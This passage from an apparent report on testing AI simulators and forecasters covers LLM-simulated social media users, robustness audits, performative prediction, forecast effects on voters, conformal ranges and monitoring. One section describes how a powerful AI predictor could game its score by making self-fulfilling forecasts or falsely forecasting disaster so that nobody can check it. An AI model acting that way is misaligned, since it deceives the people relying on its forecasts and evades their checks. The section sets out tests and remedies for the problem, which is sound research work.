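Individual agents could also reply differently from the people they simulate. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* by having three small language models, each with about 8 billion parameters, predict how real people had replied to a post or news article. The test included 650 users for each of three languages. For each user, the models received up to 29 earlier replies, a short biography that another model had written from those replies, or both.

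The predictions shared few words and phrases with the real replies. Training the models on other users' comments helped in English. In Luxembourgish, which makes up much less of language models' training data, it made the length of replies more realistic but their meaning less similar to that of the real ones. Past replies were more useful than biographies, so a developer with access to a person's real behaviour should use it directly instead of summarising it as a persona.

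One English example shows why a plausible reply isn't enough. Someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, and the real user replied, "Story of my life." The trained model replied, "You should be grateful you have a job." Both replies are plausible on social media, but the real one is sympathetic and the model's is hostile. In a simulated society, the next agent would respond to the hostile reply instead of a sympathetic one.

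This is a demanding test, since even a close friend could rarely predict someone's exact words. Larger models would probably do better. A simulated society also doesn't need every reply to be right if the errors cancel, but the developer has to show that they do.

### The right average for the wrong reason

A simulated society can match real data overall and still have the wrong mechanism, because many different mechanisms can produce the same average. Developers often cite such a match in defence of their simulations. Suppose that support for a policy stays at 50% for a year. A simulation in which nobody changes their mind would match the polls, and so would one in which 5% of supporters turn against the policy each week while 5% of opponents start supporting it.

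Now suppose a campaign halves the rate at which supporters drop away, to 2.5% a week. In the first simulation, nothing happens. In the second, support rises to 59% after ten weeks and eventually approaches

5 ÷ (5 + 2.5) = 67%

A campaign manager can't tell from the polling average which forecast to believe. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help by showing whether individuals were changing their minds. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states the general point in its title, and the Gemini results without demographic profiles are a real example.

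The mechanism may also depend on details that should not matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. They gave the agents a persona that plays strategically for the highest payoff, written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Changing only the format moved the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, while the same change moved it by 1 point in another model.

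Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network and found that polarisation depended on how often like-minded agents were connected and on which agents had the most connections. This is less worrying, because both factors may matter in real networks too, but it means developers have to measure them rather than pick convenient values.

One proposal is to run *robustness audits*, in which researchers change the simulation's design in reasonable ways and check whether the conclusion still holds. The amount of checking should depend on the claim. Someone looking for ideas only needs to show that a result does not depend on a single prompt, model or random run. A claim about why a society becomes polarised also requires tests that vary the agents' memory, their contacts and the platform's rules. Policy advice needs the most checking, because people may act on it.

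An audit can show that a conclusion is fragile, but not that it is true. A simulator that predicts success for every new product would give the same answer however its personas were formatted. Stability is worth testing first because the test takes little effort and needs no new human data, but the simulator's predictions still have to be compared with real outcomes afterwards.

### Hits that nobody could have picked

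Real societies limit how well even a simulated society with the right mechanism could forecast. The clearest evidence is the Music Lab experiment in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). On a website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. The website randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

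All eight worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listeners, and all started with no downloads, but their hits differed. The song "Lockdown", for example, ranked 26th among listeners who saw no download counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could rank almost anywhere. When the website listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts more noticeable, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

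A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose two songs are equally good, and each new listener downloads one of them. The chance of choosing song A is

(A's downloads + 1) ÷ (all downloads + 2)

The first listener is equally likely to choose either song. If that person picks A, the second has a two-thirds chance of choosing A, and each later download also makes the next listener more likely to choose the same song. After many listeners, A's share of the downloads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Without social influence, its share after 700 downloads would almost certainly be between 46% and 54%.

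Even someone who knew this rule perfectly could say only, with 90% confidence, that A's final share will be between 5% and 95%. More detailed agents would not narrow this range, but waiting for early downloads would. If A has 15 of the first 20 downloads, its expected final share is 73%, with a 95% range of about 53% to 89%. So a forecaster can do better by restarting the forecast from early data, as weather services do, than by trying to pick hits before their release.

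Listeners in the Music Lab knew nothing about the bands, so success may be easier to predict for a famous singer's next album. But a study of Twitter suggests that substantial limits remain even with much more information. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues (2016) used data on users, content and each user's past success to predict how widely posts would be shared. Their best models explained less than half of the variation.

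Poor models or missing data could also explain that result, so they simulated posts spreading through an artificial network where they knew everything. Prediction was much better when all posts were equally contagious and the forecaster knew exactly how contagious they were. Small differences in contagiousness, or small errors in estimating it, sharply lowered the limit on accuracy, to levels not far from the real results.

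A good simulated society should therefore often give a wide range of outcomes. A developer could test this against Music Lab by running a simulation many times from the same start and checking whether the results vary as much as they did across the eight worlds. If the same song wins every time, the simulator is overconfident, even if that song is the most likely winner.

### Baselines: polls, markets and a direct question

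A simulated society is worth running only if it forecasts better than simpler methods. For an election, the obvious baseline is a polling average. For other public events, it may be the latest price on a prediction market. A third baseline, which takes almost no effort, is to give a language model the same documents and ask it directly for a probability.

Asking an AI system directly for a forecast is now a baseline that is hard for a simulator to beat. AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported. In a separate Metaculus comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems tied statistically, according to Ben Wilson's summary. Such systems generally search for news and estimate a probability, without simulating a population.

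These results are, in a sense, evidence that AI can predict society, but not that simulating thousands of talking agents improves a forecast. Agents that use the same underlying model might add useful information about how people influence each other, or they might only add noise to what the model could have answered in one step.

A buyer of MiroFish or a similar tool can ask for a prospective test that separates the two.

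1. Choose questions with a clear outcome, such as whether a petition will pass 100,000 signatures by a certain date. Include events that are likely to fizzle out, since a tool for simulating controversy may predict too much of it.
2. Give the same documents to the simulated society and to its underlying model on the same day, and ask each for a probability. If the tool produces only a written report, decide beforehand how to turn the report into a number.
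3. Store both forecasts, along with any market price or polling average, and later compare their Brier scores.
4. Repeat some of the simulations with different random choices and differently formatted personas. If the probability moves a lot, the average of several runs is the fairer entry.

The test needs many questions. If the difference between the two Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the tester needs about 125 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.05, and almost 800 for an advantage of 0.02. A handful of striking successes in a sales presentation is very weak evidence, particularly if the company chose them after the outcomes were known.

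### The case for exploratory use

Defenders of simulated people can accept most of these criticisms. They argue that a simulation can be useful without replacing a survey, because the alternative is often no evidence at all. A charity with 40 possible appeals can't afford to test them all on real people. If a simulated audience ranks them fairly well, the charity can test only the top five on real people. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the predicted effects are twice as large as the real ones, as long as their order is roughly right. Bickley recommends using simulations this way, to supplement small pilot studies, and Maier and colleagues suggest it for products.

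Simulated respondents can also find a confusing question before a survey goes out, or suggest objections that its designers had missed. A simulated society might reveal that an online rumour could spread in a way nobody had considered. Researchers can check these ideas without trusting the simulator.

Recht raises a different problem for critics, that surveys have faults of their own. When a simulated sample disagrees with an online panel of paid volunteers, the panel isn't obviously right. This is a good reason to compare both with votes or purchases where possible. It is a weaker argument for simulation, because the language model learned about opinion partly from surveys and online writing and may reproduce their faults.

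Exploratory use can still lose good ideas, because nobody tests the ones that the simulation rejects. The lost ideas are likely to be unfamiliar ones. Maier and colleagues expect their method to work only for products discussed at length in the training data, and Bickley has similar doubts about new issues and about communities with little presence online. The charity can check for this by including a few of the 35 rejected appeals, chosen at random, in its test on real people. If these appeals do as well as the five favourites, the simulated audience isn't helping the charity choose.

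## Allowing for forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast of an election, an epidemic or a market may change the result, because the people whose behaviour it predicts can read it and act on it. A hurricane, by contrast, takes the same path whether or not anyone forecasts it. When people respond to a forecast, the simulator's record reflects both their response and its predictive skill, and a tester has to separate the two.

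### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton contrasted Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction can alter, with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that makes people act in ways that make it true. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof that they were right. In US history, runs usually brought down only banks that were already weak, so real collapses are rarely as purely self-fulfilling as this one.

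A forecast can also make itself wrong. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation app that predicts the fastest route. If enough drivers take that route, it becomes congested and the prediction fails. An ordinary score would penalise the app even though the road was clear when it made the prediction, and would reward the rumour that caused a sound bank to fail.

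### A public forecast that comes true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review of the subject, recount. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in the same year replied that a correct public forecast can still exist. Take an invented village fair that people avoid when they expect a crowd:

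attendance = 100 − 0.8 × published forecast

Suppose that when the forecast is F people, 100 − 0.8F people come. A forecast of 100 then brings 20 people, and a forecast of 20 brings 84. The forecast comes true only if F = 100 − 0.8F, which gives F = 100 ÷ 1.8, or about 55.6. Mathematicians call this value a *fixed point*.

A graph shows how a forecast can affect the outcome and still come true. If we plot the outcome against the forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 100, the two are equal along the diagonal. At a forecast of 0 the outcome can't be below the diagonal, and at 100 it can't be above it. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true.

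Trial and error may not find that point. Suppose the organiser always publishes the last fair's attendance as the next forecast. In the last two columns, the public responds more strongly (1.2 instead of 0.8), and the correct forecast is 45.5.

| Fair | Forecast (0.8) | Attendance (0.8) | Forecast (1.2) | Attendance (1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 84 | 40 | 52 |
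| 3 | 84 | 33 | 52 | 38 |
| 4 | 33 | 74 | 38 | 55 |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 22 | 74 |

With the weaker response, each error is 80% as large as the one before, so the forecasts settle at 55.6. With the stronger one, each error is 20% larger than the last, until the fair alternates between empty and full. The forecasts settle only if attendance changes by less than the forecast does. Even with the stronger response, the organiser can find the right number by making smaller corrections. Moving the forecast only halfway towards the last attendance takes it from 50 to 45 and then to 45.5.

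There may be no correct forecast if people's response to it changes abruptly at some threshold. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe officials who order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large COVID-19 outbreak is above 50%. In their simplified case, the outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. Any forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak, and any forecast of 50% or less lets it happen, so no forecast can be correct. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved models of an economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

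Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by choosing at random. If they toss a coin to decide whether to publish 50% or 51%, the outbreak happens half the time, which roughly matches the forecasts but doesn't help a hospital. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that forecasters can always find predictions that pass a wide range of calibration tests, however the public responds. The paper also shows that such predictions may explain none of the variation in what happens. Good calibration is therefore even weaker evidence of usefulness than usual when a forecast is public.

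### Retraining on data that the model has changed

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended this reasoning to machine learning. In their example, a bank's model predicts that an applicant may default on a loan, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Standard theory assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution D. Here the distribution depends on the model's settings θ, so they write it as D(θ).

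Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining, which changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles on a single *stable* model, one that retraining would leave unchanged, if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can move when the settings change by one unit. The error measure used in training determines the other two numbers: γ is how sharply that measure curves upwards around its minimum, and β is how strongly its slope reacts to a change in the data or the settings. In the fair example with squared error, γ/β is 1 and ε is the strength of the response, 0.8 or 1.2, so the theorem gives the same dividing line. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same response, but a real public may learn to distrust a forecaster.

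A stable model is not always the most accurate one. In an example adapted from a coin-tossing problem in the same paper, a video site forecasts the chance that a football fan will click on a match, and displays the match more prominently when the forecast is higher. The true chance is 60% plus a fifth of the forecast. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which matches the true chance and has an expected Brier score of 0.188. But if the site forecasts 83%, 77% of fans click and the score improves to 0.183. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it makes fans' clicks more predictable.

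Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning, and point out that it depends on the forecaster's power. A navigation service with millions of users can change the traffic, while a small competitor mostly has to predict it.

### Measured effects on voters

Researchers have measured the effect of forecasts best in elections, where officials record who voted. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) reports two such experiments. In 2010, the researchers showed some Americans the closest available poll for a governor's race and others the most lopsided one. People changed their beliefs about how close the race was but were no more likely to vote. In 2014, the researchers sent similar information on postcards to about 80,000 households, and could rule out an increase in turnout of more than 0.8 percentage points.

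*Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2023) did find an effect in Switzerland. It compared the release dates of polls on 52 national votes with daily counts of postal ballots in Geneva. When a poll was one standard deviation closer than average, turnout rose by 0.4 points on each of the next three days, with no difference before the poll's release. Elsewhere in the country, close polls raised turnout most in places that favoured the trailing side. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the American experiments may have found nothing because both groups could also see other polls. The Swiss polls are probably a better guide to the effect of a published forecast, which would also reach a whole country at once.

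Exit polls have larger effects, presumably because they leave little doubt about the winner. Some French overseas territories used to vote after the mainland's exit polls had come out. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) estimates that knowing the result cut turnout by about 11 percentage points. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* reports a drop of 3 to 4 points after foreign media published exit polls early.

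How a forecaster states a forecast can also matter. In an experiment in *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020), a candidate with an expected 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of winning. People who saw only the expected vote share thought the candidate would get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw only the chance of winning thought the candidate would get 64.6%. In a separate game, players paid $1 to vote, then won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Voting fell by 3.4% when the forecast chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9% when it was 40 points away. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

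Lower turnout changes the winner only if one side's turnout falls more than the other's. To turn a 51–49 lead into a tie, about 4% of the leader's supporters would have to stay home while everyone else voted. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that favourites and underdogs responded differently. Real forecasts might still have unequal effects, because the American sites that published them in 2016 had left-leaning audiences.

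Forecasts can also influence the baselines that testers compare them with. On election night in 2018, a fault in FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. The Republicans' odds on a betting market then rose above 50%, and US government bond yields briefly rose. Anyone using a market price as a baseline should therefore record it before publishing the simulator's forecast.

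### Forecasting an action

Epidemic forecasts probably have larger effects, but these are harder to measure. According to *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, the United States and Britain took significant national action against COVID-19 only after Imperial College London projected millions of deaths without social distancing. The epidemic then departed from the projections. But signs of the epidemic were already widespread when the two countries acted, so the timing doesn't show how much the projections mattered. *Disentangling enforced and voluntary behaviour change during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a Dutch study, notes a similar problem with research on restrictions. Governments imposed them when the pandemic was severe, so people might have changed their behaviour anyway.

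This can mislead anyone who uses a simulator to predict the effects of an action. In a hypothetical region, officials close schools in every severe week of an epidemic and in no mild week. The table gives the number of cases in the following week.

| | Schools open | Schools closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild week | 100 | 75 (never happened) |
| Severe week | 400 (never happened) | 300 |

If officials close schools in every severe week of an epidemic and never in a mild one, a simulator whose only input is whether schools are open can forecast cases perfectly for as long as they keep doing so. For a mild week with schools closed, however, it would forecast 300 cases instead of the correct 75, as if closing schools tripled infections from 100. Adding the epidemic's severity as an input would not be enough to fix this, because the records contain no mild week with closed schools.

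The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect, so a pattern in past data may disappear when the policy changes. For example, a shop's rare surprise sales might raise the day's takings by half. If the shop starts holding a sale every Friday, customers will learn to wait, and Thursday's takings will fall. The shop could not learn this from its records of surprise sales, however many it had held. Perdomo sees forecasts that change their own outcomes as the central problem in this "Lucas critique".

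The best evidence for using a simulator this way is an experiment that assigns the action at random. The tester compares the measured effect with the simulator's predicted effect, not just the final levels. The experiment also has to resemble the planned policy. For example, testing one surprise sale provides little evidence about the effect of weekly sales.

Where an experiment is impossible, an accident of timing or law may serve as a *natural experiment*, as the Swiss poll dates did. The developer can also test the simulator on past policy changes by training it only on data from before a change, giving it the new policy, and comparing its forecast with what followed. The simulator should pass this test on several changes. Places that kept the old policy can help show what would have happened without the change.

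Forecasts can also provide evidence if the developer stores each one with its outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that this may not be enough if a forecast depends smoothly and entirely on a person's data, because two people with the same data then never receive different forecasts. Some random variation in the forecasts helps, and a cut-off may too. If a school system labels pupils as "high risk" above a certain score, researchers can compare pupils just above and just below it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a test of Wisconsin's warning system for school dropout. If the warnings work, they should prevent some of the dropouts the system predicts.

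### Checking a warning that worked

The perfect model of the boarding school outbreak forecast 219 infected pupils in week three. If the head teacher reads this forecast and cancels assemblies and sport, which halves the infection rate from the start, 80 pupils are infected that week. The perfect model's forecast is then 139 too high, while a "no change" forecast of 100 is 20 too high.

The remedy is to forecast the outcome of each likely action separately, here 219 infected if the school does nothing and 80 if it cancels activities, and to score the forecast for the action the school took. Boeken and colleagues show that this makes a correct forecast possible when the forecast affects the outcome only through the stated action, and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. If worried parents also keep their children at home, the forecast has to cover absences too. The forecaster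 must also state the effect of each action in advance, because a tester who chooses the effect afterwards can make almost any model fit.

Other checks avoid the response. A tester can score a hurricane's track instead of the number of deaths, or score epidemic forecasts only at lead times too short for new measures to have much effect. Forecasters can also keep some forecasts private until the outcome is known, though hiding a warning that might save lives is rarely acceptable. If an agency can help only half of the districts at high risk, it could choose which ones by lottery. Outcomes in the other districts would show whether the forecast was right, and comparing the two groups would show whether the help worked.

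A forecast may do harm even when it comes true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in medicine. If a model predicts that certain patients will die even with treatment, doctors may stop treating them. The patients then die, and the model looks accurate even if treatment would have saved them.

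### AI systems that could choose the outcome

Some writers on AI safety worry that a powerful predictor could select whichever self-fulfilling forecast gets the best score. Suppose that people trust an AI system so much that a bank's chance of failure, q, always equals the published forecast, p. The expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Here the forecaster can change the last term, which is normally beyond its control. A forecast of 50% is calibrated but has an expected score of 0.25, while forecasts of 0% and 100% both have an expected score of zero, which is perfect. Training on the results of published forecasts would reward both extremes equally, whether or not the bank survives. Training only on past records gives no such direct reward, because the model's output can't change events that have already happened.

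*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, suggests a way to test whether a model is biased towards futures that are easy to predict. Researchers tell the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They repeat the question after telling the model that they will ignore its answer. If the model predicts simple experiments only in the first case, that would suggest a bias. It would not be conclusive, since people who follow a model's suggestions might really choose simpler experiments.

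Forecasting the outcome of each action separately removes some of this influence, but Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can still reward a wrong forecast. If cases are easier to predict when schools are closed, a predictor could score better by falsely forecasting disaster if schools stay open. Officials would then close the schools, so nobody could check the false forecast. One remedy is for officials to occasionally choose the action at random, so that any of the forecasts might be tested. Boeken and colleagues also propose combining a proper score with the decision-maker's own measure of success.

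Their other proposal is to score only the gap between the forecast and the true chance, the first term of the formula. If the same forecast applies to two independent cases with outcomes y₁ and y₂, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals (p − q)² on average. This removes the reward for making events predictable, but it doesn't give the predictor a reason to prefer the bank's survival. It also needs at least two comparable cases, and a forecast about a single bank provides only one.

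## Deciding how far to rely on a simulator, and watching it in use

After testing a simulator, a user still has to decide what to do when it gives a 15% chance of frost. That depends on how much they would lose from a false alarm and from a missed frost. These losses also determine which of the simulator's errors matter.

### Acting on a probability

Suppose that protecting an orchard for one night costs 10, and that frost on an unprotected night costs 100. If the chance of frost is p, doing nothing costs 100p on average, so the grower should protect the trees whenever p is above

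cost of protection ÷ loss = 10 ÷ 100 = 10%

This assumes that protection always works and that the grower cares only about average cost. The table covers nights when frost actually occurs 20% of the time.

| Forecast chance of frost | Miscalibration in the Brier score | Decision | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | Protect | 10 |
| 40% | 0.04 | Protect | 10 |
| 5% | 0.0225 | Do nothing | 20 |

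The 40% forecast gets the worst score but costs the grower nothing extra. The 5% forecast doubles the cost, because it is below 10% when it should be above. This grower should check calibration around 10% before looking at any average score.

An ensemble forecast suits more users than a single forecast, which gives only a yes or a no. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares the cost of acting on a forecast with the cost of always protecting against the weather or never doing so, whichever is lower. For unusually warm weather one day ahead, acting on a single forecast cost less only if protection cost between 6% and 56% of the loss it would prevent. For an ensemble, the range was 1% to 71%.

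The best model can also change with the decision. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, simulated decisions across Europe in 2021 using a learned ensemble, ArchesWeatherGen, and ECMWF's physics-based one. Fifteen days ahead, the two had similar CRPS for temperature. With the learned model, costs would have been up to 15% lower for growers of hardy crops but up to 11% higher for growers of frost-sensitive crops. For wind farms, whose decisions depend on the whole range of wind speeds, costs hardly differed. A grower therefore can't choose between models by CRPS alone. These results can't settle the choice either, because Raeth and Ludwig made up the cost figures and scored each model against different reference data.

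### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

India's agriculture ministry faced this decision in 2025, when it sent monsoon forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers. A farmer who sows after the first rain may lose the crop if a long dry spell follows, so farmers need to know when continuous rain will start in their area.

Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested how well six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model forecast the date the monsoon starts. They counted misses and false alarms as well as the average error. In central India in 2019–2024, most models' forecasts were about two days closer to the actual start than the usual date was, at lead times up to 15 days. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than the usual date. Because the monsoon starts only once a year, they also tested most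 of the models on 1965–1978, before the models' training data began.

They considered more than the size of each model's error. They rejected FuXi because in some years it forecast no onset at all, and GraphCast because it lacked skill several weeks ahead. They could not run FuXi-S2S in real time, and GenCast needed about 100 times as much computing as the others, which made it too slow to test on enough years. That left ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM.

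*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder baseline than past onset dates alone. It also takes into account that the rains haven't started yet, which farmers can see. In one region, past dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will start in the week after 26 June. If it hasn't started by 26 June, the chance rises to 42%. A simulator could easily forecast better than past dates alone and still do worse than a farmer's own judgement.

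The AI models alone did not beat this baseline beyond one week. A statistical blend of both models with the updated chances beat it for up to four weeks in tests on 2000–2024, with a Brier score about 15% better in the first week. Some of those years were in the models' training data. In tests on 1965–1978, the blend's advantage was smaller and lasted three weeks.

In 2025 the monsoon reached southern India early, then stalled for more than two weeks. The blend's stored forecasts captured the pause, and their Brier score was about 20% better than the score from using the usual dates. These results cover only one season, and in 7 of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains had started before the first message went out.

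The messages gave probabilities rather than advice, because a farmer with savings might sow despite a 30% chance of a false start that would ruin a neighbour. Aitken and colleagues argue that the best sign of a forecast's value is whether farmers change their decisions, not whether harvests improve, since a farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed may harvest less in a wet year and still have chosen well. But people also act on bad forecasts, so this test works only if the forecast is calibrated and farmers understand it. Sending the messages cost less than half a US cent per farmer, according to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), so even a small benefit would justify the expense.

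### Alone, corrected or combined

| Way of using the simulator | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | A long live record on the same task | Nothing catches a new kind of failure |
| Recalibrated on its record | Enough past forecasts from the same version | Cannot supply missing information |
| Combined with other models | Models that make different errors | Shared errors remain |
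| As advice to a human forecaster | A forecaster who knows its usual failures | People may overrule it when it is right |
| With a solver as fallback | Trusted equations and a reliable warning sign | Some bad runs get no warning |

Recalibration works best when the errors are consistent. ECMWF's correction for hurricane winds, described earlier, did so well because nearly all the error was in one direction: the raw forecasts missed by 54 km/h on average and were too low by 53 km/h on average. *AIFS-TC* (2026) reports that in the same retrospective test, the corrected forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific missed by about 20 km/h, about the same as the official human forecasts.

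Combining models can help even when one forecasts poorly on its own. In *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, Makkuni and Joshi (2026) forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations in 60 Pennsylvania counties. A language model alone did not consistently beat simple baselines. When it instead predicted inputs, such as ventilator use, for a statistical model, the combined forecasts were more stable than the statistical model's own, though not always better than those of simpler methods. They also note that repeating last week's figure often gives the most accurate forecast, but this method can never predict a rise in admissions.

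Human forecasters can weigh a simulator's forecasts against other evidence, as hurricane forecasters already do. This is a sensible first step with a new simulator, provided that someone also stores the raw forecasts to check whether the forecasters' changes improve them.

### Ranges with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to build a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome. In the simplest version, a city takes 99 past temperature forecasts not used in training and sorts their errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 3°C, the range for tomorrow is the forecast plus or minus 3°C. As long as tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90, which would put the temperature within the range. This works for any simulator, but an inaccurate one gets very wide ranges.

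The guarantee weakens under distribution shift, because new errors no longer resemble the old ones. Suppose the range contains the temperature on 93% of ordinary days but only 63% of hot days. If one day in ten is hot, the range contains the temperature on 90% of all days, but this falls to 84% if three in ten are hot.

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) summarises two fixes. The city can give more weight to past days that resemble the new conditions, but it must know how the mix of days has changed, and similar days must still lead to similar outcomes. It can instead give more weight to recent errors, but the guarantee then gets weaker the faster conditions drift.

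*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the range after every outcome. For a 90% range, each miss widens it by nine times as much as each success narrows it, so the adjustments balance only when one forecast in ten misses. The paper tests this on GenCast, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM for 2022–2024. The original five-day ranges were mostly too narrow, while the adjusted ones contained almost exactly 90% of outcomes on average.

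This version's guarantee holds even if the climate changes, but it covers only the average miss rate over the long run. A city's 36 or so permitted misses a year could all come during its hottest weeks. On extreme days the adjusted ranges still missed too often, and for extreme rain they were barely better than the originals. The method also needs a steady supply of outcomes, which isn't available for a population forecast for 2050.

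### Handing difficult runs to a solver

A solver, a program that works from trusted equations, can take over when a learned simulator is likely to fail, but it is hard to spot those cases without running the solver every time. Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, trained networks to jump ahead by several different amounts of time, then compared one long jump with two jumps of half the length. A perfect model would give the same answer both ways, so when the two answers differ a lot, the program hands that run to the solver.

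They tested this on a chemical reaction, a gas with shock waves and a bouncing ball. Sending the quarter of runs with the most disagreement to the solver cut the average error by 43% to 52%, compared with about 25% for a random quarter. The combination was about three times as fast as the solver alone. The network alone was 72 times as fast for the reaction and 26 times as fast for the gas, but sending a quarter of the runs to the solver limits the speedup to a factor of four.

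Agreement doesn't prove that a forecast is right. In the school outbreak, a simulator that always predicts "no change" gives 100 infected whether it jumps two weeks at once or one week twice. When Lakshmanan and Chopra trained networks only for this agreement, the networks learned to return their input unchanged. And when they set the ball's gravity and bounciness far outside the range of the training data, the check did worse than chance at one lead time.

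The method therefore assumes that the network learned to make jumps of both lengths from real solutions, and that its errors make the two predictions disagree. It also needs past runs like the new ones to set the threshold.

### Certificates for long rollouts

*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) proposes calculating in advance how long a rollout can be trusted. It uses the earlier formula T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀), but takes λ, the rate at which small errors grow, from the learned model itself. The strictest version requires small errors to grow or shrink at definite rates everywhere in the system, a condition called uniform hyperbolicity. Where this condition fails, the method is meant to give no certificate. Even Lorenz's three-variable system from 1963 doesn't meet it.

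Another of Wang's certificates covers new situations instead of longer times. If the real system and the model share an exact symmetry, such as behaving the same way after a rotation, the model's error in the rotated situation is the same as in the original one, though it can still be large in both.

Wang tested the time limits on a 40-variable version of Lorenz 96 by using them to schedule new observations within a fixed budget. Forecasts exceeded the permitted error 10% of the time when the limits came from a model that respected the system's symmetry, and 63% of the time when they came from an ordinary model. The ordinary model's λ was about 3.4 times too high, so its schedule used up the budget too early. In May's insect population, the same overestimate would shorten a 17-step limit to five steps.

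Correcting the ordinary model's limits with held-out data closed the gap, so a measured error curve can serve much the same purpose with fewer assumptions where past data exist. A λ that is too low would be more dangerous, because the certificate would last too long. The learned weather models that magnify tiny errors too slowly could have this fault.

### Watching for failure

An unchanged simulator can fail if its inputs change. AIFS did very well when it first went live, but then began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) traces this "rain pox" to an upgrade of its physics-based system, which altered the soil moisture in the starting conditions. AIFS had learned a false link between soil moisture and rain. ECMWF corrected the inputs and retrained the model. A daily check that each input was within its usual range for the place and season might have revealed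 the change before the rain scores did.

Before the next upgrade, in May 2026, ECMWF found that the new starting conditions would make AIFS worse, so it adapted the model's training (ECMWF, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*). It also gave users several months of test data. At the same time, it stopped running outside models such as GraphCast and Aurora in real time because of how the upgrade affected them, as Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) explain in *Farewell to the external AI models*.

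Users should retest after any update to the simulator or its inputs, and run the old version alongside the new one until the tests are finished. Between updates, they should keep a rolling score against the baseline. They should also record the baseline's version, because a simulator can seem to get worse when only the baseline has improved. For example, *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) points out that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble changed several times between 2020 and 2025.

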